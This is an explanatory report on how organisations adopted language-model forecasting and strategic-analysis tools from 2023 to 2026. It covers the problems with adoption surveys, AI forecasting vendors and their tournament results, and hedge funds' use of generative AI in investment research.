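# Who adopts language-model forecasting and strategic analysis tools, 2023 to 2026

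## What counts as adoption and how it is measured

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, write and reason. Much of their use at work is drafting and summarising. From 2023 on, some organisations also began using them for work closer to that of an intelligence analyst or a pollster, such as researching a question, estimating the probability of an event, playing the part of voters or describing how a crisis could unfold. Hedge funds, consultancies, campaigns and lobbyists have uses for such work, and so do parliaments, citizens' assemblies and ordinary voters. An open question is whether organisations that pursue one measurable goal adopt these tools sooner than bodies that deliberate. If they do, the groups that try to influence public decisions might become better at anticipating events than the people who make those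 decisions.

In this report, an optimising actor is an organisation that pursues a narrow, measurable goal, such as returns, votes or a change in a bill. A hedge fund is the clearest example, because its investors can judge its success by a single figure. A deliberating body is a legislature, assembly or public that must weigh many goals and justify its choices, so no single figure can measure its success.

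The two terms fit roles better than institutions, and the line between them blurs in several places. A political party campaigns for votes and then legislates, often with some of the same staff, and it can use one chatbot subscription for both jobs. A consultancy pursues revenue, but its client may be a ministry that has to defend the advice in public. A citizen is part of a deliberating public on polling day, but becomes a small optimising actor on opening an account at a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

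### Four levels of use

"Adoption" can mean any of four things. General use is any use of a language model at work, including drafting and summarising. Analytical use is using a language model to research or assess a question that a decision depends on. Purpose-built use is using a system made for forecasting, scenarios or simulated opinion. Decision use requires evidence that the tool's output was used in making a decision.

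A hypothetical analyst at a company that buys wheat uses the same chatbot and subscription for both general and analytical purposes. She first asks it to shorten an email and summarise a forty-page crop report, which is general use. She then asks how often a certain exporting country has restricted grain sales in the last twenty years, and what harvests and prices looked like each time. This is analytical use because her company must decide that week whether to buy ahead.

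After lunch she opens an AI forecasting system, which combines a language model with search, prompts and statistical correction to give probabilities for future events. It gives a 30% chance of an export ban before March. This counts as purpose-built use, as would opening a scenario tool, which sets out how a situation could develop and what would follow from each choice, or questioning synthetic respondents, simulated people whom a language model plays in place of real ones. At four she puts the 30% in a memo. The purchasing director then buys an extra two months' supply of wheat and cites the figure as a reason in the minutes, which counts as decision use.

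The levels of adoption do not always occur in order. An employee could put a general-purpose model's answer straight into a decision memo, which would be decision use without any purpose-built tool. If a director had already decided to make a purchase, a forecasting system that supported it would have changed nothing, and an outsider would need the minutes to distinguish this from a case where the forecast affected the decision. Decision use bears most directly on power and is the hardest to observe. General use is the easiest to count, because an official can ask a company whether it used AI in the past two weeks, and a single use is enough for a yes.

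Figures for the lower levels are therefore weak evidence about the top one. In a survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries by the consultancy Deloitte, 81% said AI had sped up decision-making and execution, but only 15% reported significant or fundamental changes in how they decide, according to IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026). Deloitte sells advice on AI, so the 15% figure is more believable than the 81%.

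A survey of 196 financial firms by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, came closer to measuring decision use. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the firms use AI and 80% deploy agentic tools, which carry out many steps on their own, but only 2% give those agents broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. A recommendation that someone follows still counts as decision use, so the true share must be well above 2%, though how far above is unknown.

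### What surveys catch and miss

Most evidence about general use comes from surveys. They reach organisations that publish nothing about themselves, and repeating the same question can show trends. But small changes in wording change the results a lot.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). It now asks about use in any business function. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) puts the measured rate at about 10% before the change and about 18% after it. Very little of that jump can have come from firms using AI more, because the new question counts light, general use that the old one was meant to exclude.

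The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces the new question, whose examples now include forecasting and pricing. Firms can still answer only yes, no or "do not know", so the answers don't distinguish businesses that forecast with AI from those that write advertisements with it, and the forecasting may not involve a language model. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first responses after the change, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

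Measured adoption also depends on whether a survey counts people or institutions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms where senior executives reported AI adoption.

These can all be true at once because large firms are few but employ many people. Suppose 99 firms have four employees each, one firm has 500, and only the largest uses AI. Then 1% of firms use AI, but 56% of workers (500 of 896) work at a firm that does.

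Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because of such differences in samples and units, but later Census figures make that harder to accept. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey answers by employment and gets 32%. Weighting therefore closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from whom the surveyors asked and how. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Allen suggests that leaders may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

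Comparisons of political institutions can mislead in the same way. A parliament where one committee clerk uses a chatbot can count as a user in a survey of parliaments but add almost nothing to the usage rate in a survey of parliamentary staff.

Adoption figures also vary with who runs the survey. Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses, found that 88% of small British firms use AI regularly, according to ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption*. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 28% among firms with fewer than ten staff in June 2026. Goldman Sachs found 86% among 2,473 alumni of its own training programme for American small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). In the Census data that Willison charts, the figure is between 21% and 24% for every size class below 50 employees.

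Gaps like these can arise without any dishonesty, because of who is surveyed and who responds. Owners who sign up for a bank's growth course are not typical owners, and people who use a technology are more likely to answer questions about it. Trade associations have the same problem when they survey their members. One survey of hedge fund managers, for instance, comes from the managers' own trade association.

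Such surveys are still useful for tracking trends, because each round has much the same bias. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it for written marketing fell from 74% to 65%. This is some of the better evidence that ordinary businesses are moving from general towards analytical use.

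Official surveys can also be skewed by who answers. The Census Bureau sends its questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses at a time and, by Allen's count, was getting about 20,000 replies in late 2025. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned a representative sample of UK businesses and completed 3,503 interviews. They found that 32% used AI, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). A separate ONS survey found a similar share, 35%, among firms with ten or more staff, which makes both results more credible.

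Surveys of institutions also miss shadow use, which is staff using AI tools without their organisation's approval or knowledge. The ONS found that 55% of British workers use AI for work or education, while 35% of firms report using it. Part of that gap comes from self-employed people and workers who use AI for evening classes, so it overstates how much AI use managers are unaware of.

The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) shows a similar difference among more than 1,500 lawyers, accountants, risk specialists and government professionals. While 40% say their organisation uses generative AI, more than half personally use public tools such as ChatGPT. The institute's parent company sells research software to these professions. Allen doubts that shadow use still explains much of the disagreement between American surveys, given how many executives now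 report adoption. Shadow use may matter more where rules are strict. A legislature that forbids chatbots probably leads some people to use them secretly, so its measured adoption is lower than its actual adoption.

### Evidence other than surveys

Companies that sell forecasting systems or synthetic respondents often name their customers. These disclosures are almost the only direct evidence of purpose-built use, and they can be quite specific about who bought what. But vendors choose which customers to name, and they leave out those that asked not to be named. The disclosures also don't distinguish daily users from customers that ran a three-month trial.

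Hedge funds have particular reasons to want secrecy, because a trading method loses value once rivals copy it. They also have some reason to boast, since investors like to hear about AI. Published accounts can therefore understate or overstate how much funds use these tools.

Official approvals are better documented. When a parliament's administration licenses a chatbot for staff, there is usually a record of the date, the product and the conditions of use. An approval proves only that staff have permission, because they may have used the tool for a year beforehand or may never open it. Approvals also become known mainly where the public has some right to know about them, and a fund that licenses the same chatbot need not disclose it.

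Researchers can also look for traces of AI in published text, as they have with speeches in parliament. Language models favour certain words and phrases, and a sudden rise in their frequency after late 2022 suggests that people have been drafting with a model. The main advantage of this method is that it picks up shadow use. However, it misses text that a person has edited well, changes in fashion can look like AI use, and it works more reliably on thousands of documents than on one. It can also rarely show adoption above the level of general use. If the wheat analyst had written her memo herself, nothing in the text would show where the 30% came from.

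Company disclosures, such as annual reports, regulatory filings and job advertisements, provide weaker evidence of adoption. A firm that hires engineers to build language-model research tools is probably building them. But "AI" in a filing may refer to statistical methods the firm has used for years, and statements to investors seldom make clear whether a tool's output is used in decisions.

Payment records don't depend on survey respondents, who may forget what they use or give answers that flatter them. By September 2026, more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, were paying for an AI product, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Those businesses are all Ramp customers and may not be representative of businesses nationally. Payment records also miss free tools, which the ONS found to be the most common way for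 businesses in manufacturing, retail and hospitality to access AI.

The available evidence differs by group. Legislatures produce approvals and transcripts, while funds produce filings and anonymous survey replies. Comparing a fund with a parliament therefore often means comparing two methods of measurement. The direction of the error is unclear, because secrecy hides some of the funds' use of these tools and promotional surveys exaggerate it.

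### The base rate in 2026

Any claim that a group is ahead needs an ordinary rate to be ahead of. These are the most useful official figures for 2026.

| Who is counted | Share using AI | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | 24.2% | 19 October to 1 November | IBTimes UK |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | average of six surveys to October | Willison |
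| US finance and insurance firms | 33.9% | survey ending 3 May | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US workers, generative AI for their job | 43% | early 2026 | ONS |
| UK firms with 10 or more staff, any AI | 35% | June | ONS |
| UK firms with 10 or more staff, language models | 18% | June | ONS |
| Workers in Great Britain, for work or education | 55% | May to June | ONS |

The latest figures for wealthy countries as a whole are a year older. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports OECD estimates that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of those with at least 250.

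Most of this use is limited. Among UK firms that use AI, only 10% told the ONS that they use it extensively. In the United States, 57% of adopting firms use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. None of these official series isolates analytical use or the use of forecasting systems, so they provide a base rate only for general AI use.

The right comparison also depends on the group. Hedge funds belong to a sector where AI use is already high. Around the end of 2025, 50% to 60% of very large American firms in finance, information and professional services used AI. If a survey found that 60% of big fund managers used chatbots, their rate would be roughly level with that of these firms, though well above the national 24%. A survey of parliamentary staff or lobbyists counts people, so the right comparison is with the figures for workers, 43%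 and 55%.

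## AI forecasting companies and who buys from them

Most evidence about who buys AI forecasting systems comes from the few young companies that sell them, such as Mantic, Preseen, FutureSearch and Cassi, because official surveys don't cover these systems separately. The companies' accuracy is better documented than their customer lists, because public tournaments score their forecasts against those of people.

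### How a system reaches a probability

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system and wrote about it in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. "Will it work?" is too vague to score later, so Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. That wording was still ambiguous, because the rate could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year.

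The system then started several agents, each a language model that searches for part of the answer. After two minutes, three agents were running, and the system had read 16 websites and was researching whether a technical standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8 in credits.

The answer included several reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work have not produced a vaccine. The project's own plan puts its first products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. Many people won't bother to use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, so it would be hard to show that they had halved even if they had. Low probabilities are normal when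 an outcome depends on a chain of events. If four things must all happen, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%.

Mantic, a London company, explains how its own system turns research into a number in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. (Thinking Machines is an AI lab whose training service Mantic uses, and it later invested in Mantic.) After the search agents finish, a language model sets out several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each one a weight, and estimates how the chance builds up over time in each. The probability that the event happens before a date *T* is then

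*P(T) = w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + …*

where *w* is the weight of a scenario, *F(T)* is the chance that the event has happened by *T* if that scenario is the right one, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the question is whether a government will fall before March. The model gives a weight of 0.3 to a scenario where the coalition splits over the budget, with a 50% chance of a fall by March, and 0.7 to one where the coalition holds together, with a 5% chance. The forecast is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%.

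Simple methods used to do about as well as elaborate ones. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments for people and bots, enters its own bots, all using one plain prompt. The instructions are to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes", and to lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, which suggests that building a more elaborate system around the model has begun to help.

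Part of that machinery combines several forecasts into one. A single run can go wrong by misreading one article, and averaging several runs reduces the effect of such errors, especially if the runs tend to make different mistakes. In Mantic's tests, the best mixture used two forecasts from a model Mantic had trained and one each from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that combining just those two added little.

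Many systems finish with a statistical correction based on their past record. If events that a system put at 80% have happened 86% of the time, its forecasts are too close to 50%. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form converts the probability to odds and raises the odds to a fixed power. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) raised to the power of 1.3 become about 6 to 1 (86%), and the same correction lowers a 7% forecast to about 3%. Some builders also cap their forecasts at, say, 97%, because one confident mistake can cancel the gains from many bold forecasts.

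Companies can also train the underlying model. Mantic took an open model from OpenAI, gave it about 10,000 questions about events after its training data ended, and rewarded it for putting more probability on the actual outcome. On a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. But the original model with Mantic's research and tools did better than the trained model without them. So a customer who already pays for a good chatbot would mainly be buying the research process.

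### How accurate the systems are

Mantic measured that improvement on questions whose answers it already knew. Such tests are quick, but if a search turns up one article written after the event, the system has seen the answer. Tournaments about future events avoid this problem.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus built a bot team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not influence the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compared the two teams.

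On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the bots gave an event a 70% chance, the professionals gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The bot team's average score rose from −20.03 over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 (95% confidence interval −28.63 to −11.41) to −1.25 in spring 2026 (−4.87 to 2.37). The bots gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did in the earlier quarter, and roughly 1% less in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the team's latest average as −0.26, a change from spring too small to distinguish from chance.

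| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results don't prove that the teams are equal, because the spring interval includes the possibility that the bots are nearly five points behind. The professionals also scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

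The headline scores make any one product look somewhat better than it is, because the bot team pooled ten bots from different makers, while a customer normally gets one company's system. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Mantic's bot finished behind all ten professionals. By summer, only four of the professionals beat every bot, so single systems are catching up too.

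AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. A bot called laertes won, and Mantic's came second. People had taken the top two places in the previous Cup. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

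The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals, though, because it has only about fifty questions, all settled within about four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Preseen's bot came third in spring and had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer, with no sign that the product had become worse, so the results of one Cup are a poor basis for choosing between two companies.

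ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose probability estimates have been among the most accurate over many questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

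Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has business to lose, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters in the benchmark worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while in their normal work they discuss questions in teams. An earlier AI model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prediction-market prices the model was shown, so it may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment adds that when the Financial Times tested an AI system on past US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, the system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

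How much it matters that a system copies market prices depends on the customer. A hedge fund makes money from a forecast only when it differs from the market price and is right, so a copy of the price is worthless to the fund. A ministry that wants to know whether a neighbouring country will close a border may have no market to consult, so a system as good as a market would be an improvement.

The tournaments have some ties to the industry. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was previously chief technology officer at Metaculus, and other senior staff also came from there, according to FutureSearch. But the scoring follows fixed rules and most outcomes are public, which leaves little room for favouritism. More evidence is due soon. Metaculus's autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

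### What a forecast costs

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times article. At $8 each, the same money would buy 1,250 forecasts like Alexander's. Few organisations would pay a panel of experts to judge a charity they had just read about, but $8 is little enough to spend without much thought.

FutureSearch gives new users $20 in free credits and prices each question by its complexity. FutureTools (2026), a not very reliable directory of AI products, lists prices of $0.15 to $2 per question. The difference from Alexander's $8 could reflect a price cut, a cheaper setting or a mistake in the directory. Prices for large customers are not public. The Economist's reporter assumed that companies selling to hedge funds and governments charge more.

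A single forecast costs so little that price cannot explain why a citizen or a parliamentary committee would go without one. Constant monitoring is expensive. A trading desk that updated its forecasts on 500 questions every day would pay $4,000 a day at Alexander's price, or about $1.5 million a year. FutureSearch also offers a software interface for forecasting in bulk. An example on its website takes a list of researchers and estimates each one's chance of leaving to found an AI start-up by the end of 2027.

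Some people and organisations build their own forecasting tools instead of buying them, so even a complete list of the sellers' customers would leave out some users. The hedge fund Bridgewater has built its own forecaster, and a lone developer spent a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the summer Cup.

### Customers and backers

Mantic has revealed more about its customers than the other companies have, though it declines to name them. Co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers use its forecasts when making trading decisions. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, and it has worked for the British government.

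Shevlane comes closest to describing the use of forecasts in decisions when discussing trading, but no trader has publicly confirmed the claim. A company that can anticipate a rule has more time to prepare for it or lobby against it, so the work on forecasting regulation may be closely connected to influencing it.

Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in the same article that "the quickest buyers are normally the hedge funds", because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Aaron Rosenberg of Radical Ventures, a Mantic investor and board member, also says that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager. He adds that companies and government agencies around the world have shown interest and that some have already integrated Mantic's system.

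This agreement is some evidence, because the two companies compete and have no obvious reason to coordinate their accounts. But both have a motive to mention hedge funds, since traders lose money on bad forecasts and having them as customers suggests that a product is accurate. Veselovsky's remark is also about how quickly customers buy. A fund can sign up for a product within weeks, while a ministry may need months to approve a supplier, so funds could make up most of the early customers but only a small part of the eventual market.

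Evidence about the other companies is thinner:

- **FutureSearch.** Schwarz says that some customers may want help deciding which medical treatments to fund. FutureTools lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as research customers, which would need confirmation from one of them.
- **Cassi.** The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025), which advised on its £500,000 funding round, describes a product for government, finance and critical infrastructure. Cassi's chief executive, Keith Dear, is a former adviser to the British prime minister and serves as a Royal Air Force reservist, according to the defence exhibition DSEI. Those connections could open doors, but they are not sales.
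- **Sooth Labs.** This start-up by former Meta employees was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). It plans to forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses.

Some sellers also use these tools themselves. FutureSearch trades on the prediction market Kalshi with a portfolio that started at $100,000 and grew 6% between June and September 2026, and one of Preseen's founders made far more there.

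UA.News' *Israeli startup 42AI announces $62.5 million for human behavior model* reports that 42AI works with ten large brokerages, which use its model to predict how their own clients will trade. The forecasts come from a model of customer behaviour, and a language model only writes the explanations, so the product falls outside this report's definition of an AI forecasting system. It does show that financial firms pay for predictions about people who may not know they are the subject of them.

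Investors are easier to identify than customers. DRW, a trading firm that also backs start-ups, joined Mantic's first round, of $4 million, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Microsoft's venture fund joined the $25 million round a year later. DRW's investment shows only that it expected Mantic to become more valuable, though it may well want to use Mantic's forecasts too. Similarly, *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), by Preseen's lead investor, discusses funds, reinsurers and intelligence analysts. Preseen could serve these groups, but the piece doesn't establish that any of them has bought anything.

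Executive governments appear among the customers, though only in Mantic's account. None of the founders and investors quoted here mentions a parliament, a political party or a citizens' assembly. This is weak evidence that such bodies aren't customers, since sellers prefer to talk about impressive or lucrative clients, but it fits the idea that deliberative bodies are slower to buy purpose-built tools.

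A confirmed purchase doesn't show whether the forecasts change anything. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that once forecasts are accurate, the main challenge may be working out how to use them. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance, and Preseen a 2.2% chance, of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Alexander, whose political allies had put money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at and kept hoping. That may have been the right decision, but a survey would still count Alexander as a user.

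### What could be checked

Government purchases are the easiest to verify because the public can learn a lot from procurement records. For example, the UK Defence Journal reported that Britain's Ministry of Defence published a notice on 4 June 2026 about Project Strong, a prototype AI system that combines intelligence and generates possible courses of action. Project Strong isn't a forecasting system of the kind Mantic sells. No comparable notice has come to light for Mantic's British work, so the department, date and value remain unknown. The contract may have been too small to require a notice, or Mantic may have worked as a subcontractor. A freedom of information request to the likely departments could show whether the work was a short trial or a continuing service.

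Private customers are harder to trace, but sellers could publish useful numbers without naming anyone. A count of paying customers by sector would show whether hedge funds dominate, and renewal rates would separate regular users from those who tried the product once. The two UK regulators that already survey financial firms about AI could also ask whether a firm pays for probabilities of future events, and whether traders must record when they act on one. The second answer would be more valuable, because outsiders now have only founders' claims about whether customers use the forecasts to make decisions.

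## Hedge funds

A hedge fund invests money for pension funds, endowments and wealthy people, and usually keeps a share of the profits. If it can predict a company's revenue slightly better than other investors can, it can trade on that prediction the same day. Few organisations can turn a better forecast into a measurable result so quickly, so if measurable goals lead to early adoption, hedge funds should be among the earliest adopters. Almost all fund managers now use language models, and about half use them for investment research, but far fewer let the models choose investments.

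### What fund managers report

In the first half of 2025, the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), the hedge funds' trade body, surveyed 150 fund managers who together managed about $788 billion. 95% of respondents used generative AI at work, up from 86% in 2023, according to AIMA's *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025). In practice, this mostly meant ChatGPT and other language models.

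That 95% covers any use at all, including polishing a letter to investors. AIMA's full report, *Charting the course*, includes a separate question about investment decisions, for which each manager could choose only one answer. In 2025, 46% said their firm used generative AI to enhance research, up from 35% in 2023. Half said they did not use it in the front office, which researches and makes investments. About 4% chose one of the other two answers, improving stock selection or testing an investment thesis.

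Those two answers had received about 8% in 2023. The share of managers using generative AI anywhere in the front office therefore rose from about 43% to 50%, a smaller increase than one might infer from the research figure. AIMA's first survey had 157 respondents, according to Markets Media. With samples of this size, a seven-point change could easily be due to chance.

Another question in the same survey gives a lower figure for research. When AIMA asked respondents which activities they used generative AI for, less than a third chose investment-based research and data analytics. Three differences in wording could explain this:

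- The first question was about the firm, while the second was about "you". A compliance officer whose colleagues research shares with ChatGPT could truthfully say yes to the first and no to the second.
- The list of activities also included general research, summarising documents and writing code. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a company's results could have chosen any of these.
- "Data analytics" suggests more technical work than "research purposes", so some people who only read and ask questions may have left it out.

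The gap between the two answers is at least 12 points, slightly more than the 11-point rise in research use between 2023 and 2025. A comparison of hedge funds with another group could easily be misleading if the surveys worded the question differently.

Only 3% of the 150 respondents, or four or five managers, used generative AI for portfolio optimisation (deciding how much of each investment to hold). Nobody had reported this use in 2023, but the number is too small to establish a trend.

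The figure was 6% among managers with less than $1 billion. They made up 40% of the sample, so nearly all of those four or five were small. Half of the small managers had no restrictions on generative AI tools, about six times the rate among larger managers. Larger managers were more likely to have trained their staff and used the tools for a wider range of tasks. They also relied less on public chatbots and more on in-house versions, which can draw on the firm's own data without exposing it to outsiders. Large funds may get more from a chatbot, even though small funds can start using one as soon as it comes out.

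AIMA has since written a better questionnaire, the *2026 Generative Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire* (2026), which asks whether generative AI is a core part of the workflow, an occasional aid or unused at each of five stages, from generating ideas to monitoring risk. The answers would distinguish funds that rely on a model every day from those where an analyst has only briefly tried one. No results had been found by early December 2026.

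In a separate survey of more than 100 hedge fund managers for Hedgeweek's *Age of AI II*, two-thirds said their staff used AI regularly, well below the 95% in AIMA's survey who reported any use. The gap is probably due to the stricter question rather than a fall in use since 2025.

### Why other surveys find less adoption

In a Bloomberg survey of about 150 quantitative specialists, 54% had not adopted generative AI, according to A-Team Insight's *GenAI Yet to Dominate Quant Teams, Bloomberg Survey Finds*. This may be surprising, because quantitative funds trade according to mathematical models. Hedgeweek's *Quants turn to sector-specific data as AI use in research matures* reports more precisely that the non-adopters had yet to begin using it in "live research workflows", so they could include people who were testing a model or used one only for emails.

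The remaining 46% equals AIMA's figure for research. The match is partly a coincidence, because Bloomberg surveyed individual quants, analysts and data scientists, while AIMA asked about firms of all kinds. Still, both surveys suggest that about half of this industry had brought language models into investment research.

Bloomberg attributes the slow uptake to data that isn't ready for the technology. It sells data to these teams, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. The quantitative managers AIMA interviewed instead found language models too unreliable for analysing data or running a trading model, though helpful for ideas and research. Investors also expect a quantitative strategy to be explainable and verifiable. Managers of trend-following futures funds were among the least likely to use generative AI in the front office, and many didn't expect that to change.

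This objection has become weaker because a language model no longer has to do the arithmetic itself. CFM, an $18 billion quantitative fund in Europe, told AIMA it was working on an agent that writes code, runs it in a closed environment and tries again if the code fails. A person can check the code, rerun it and get the same result, although the model may still have chosen the wrong calculation.

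Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* reports much lower adoption. Morningstar, which rates investment funds, reviewed about 3,200 strategies in 2026, most of them ordinary investment funds rather than hedge funds. It found meaningful AI integration at fewer than 20 firms, mostly ones with long-established quantitative teams, such as BlackRock and AQR. Morningstar also counted older machine learning, meaning statistical models trained for one task, such as predicting returns from past prices. That is why quantitative firms lead in its study, while many quantitative specialists in Bloomberg's study had not started with generative AI.

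The number is also low because Morningstar required AI to be a core part of how a firm invests. An analyst who uses ChatGPT for a first look at an industry would not count, though Morningstar's interviews suggest that most managers who pick individual companies use AI this way. Magallanes, a Spanish fund manager, gave ChatGPT to the whole firm after initial scepticism and compared the effect to having several junior analysts available around the clock.

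Two other 2026 surveys covered separate stages of investing. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February and March. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% had integrated AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, but only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions about recommendations or trades. Mint's *Only 8% of fund managers report improved investment returns from AI adoption* (2026) gives Mercer's figures by stage. The South African firm 27four surveyed 102 local managers, and iAfrica's *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI* reports the results.

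| Survey | Technology | Research | Portfolio construction | Trade execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMA, 2025 | Generative AI | 46% | 3% (optimisation) | Not reported |
| Mercer, 2026 | Any AI | 49% | 13% | 7% |
| 27four, 2026 (AI users only) | Any AI | 90% | 21% | 2% |

The three surveys' levels of use aren't comparable, but in all three, use drops steeply after the research stage. Low figures for portfolio construction mainly show that managers keep the final choice, and AI may still have considerable influence on trades. If a model picks the ten companies that an analyst reads about, it has already ruled out thousands of others, yet the manager who then chooses two of the ten may sincerely say that people make all the decisions.

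### How Bridgewater's forecaster works

Forecasting start-ups say they serve hedge funds, and some funds have also built their own tools. Bridgewater, an American hedge fund firm with about $102 billion, has published a technical account of one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the probability of events from news and other text. The paper distinguishes this from statistical forecasting, which relies on tables of past data. For example, a report that a building's foundations are shifting should lower the expected price of the house next door, but such a report is hard to put in a table.

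Suppose Bridgewater wants to know whether a central bank will cut interest rates before June. Several agents research the question separately, and each uses what it finds to choose its next search. An agent that reads about a surprising speech by one of the bank's governors might look up how the other governors voted at the last meeting. Each agent then gives the probability of a cut and its reasoning.

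If three agents answer 25%, 30% and 70%, the average is about 42%. Alur and colleagues found simple averaging hard to beat. When they had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did substantially worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight.

They then used the model as a supervisor agent, which looks for points where the forecasts differ and runs its own searches to resolve them. In the example, it might find that the 70% forecast relied on a speech from the previous year, and settle on 30%.

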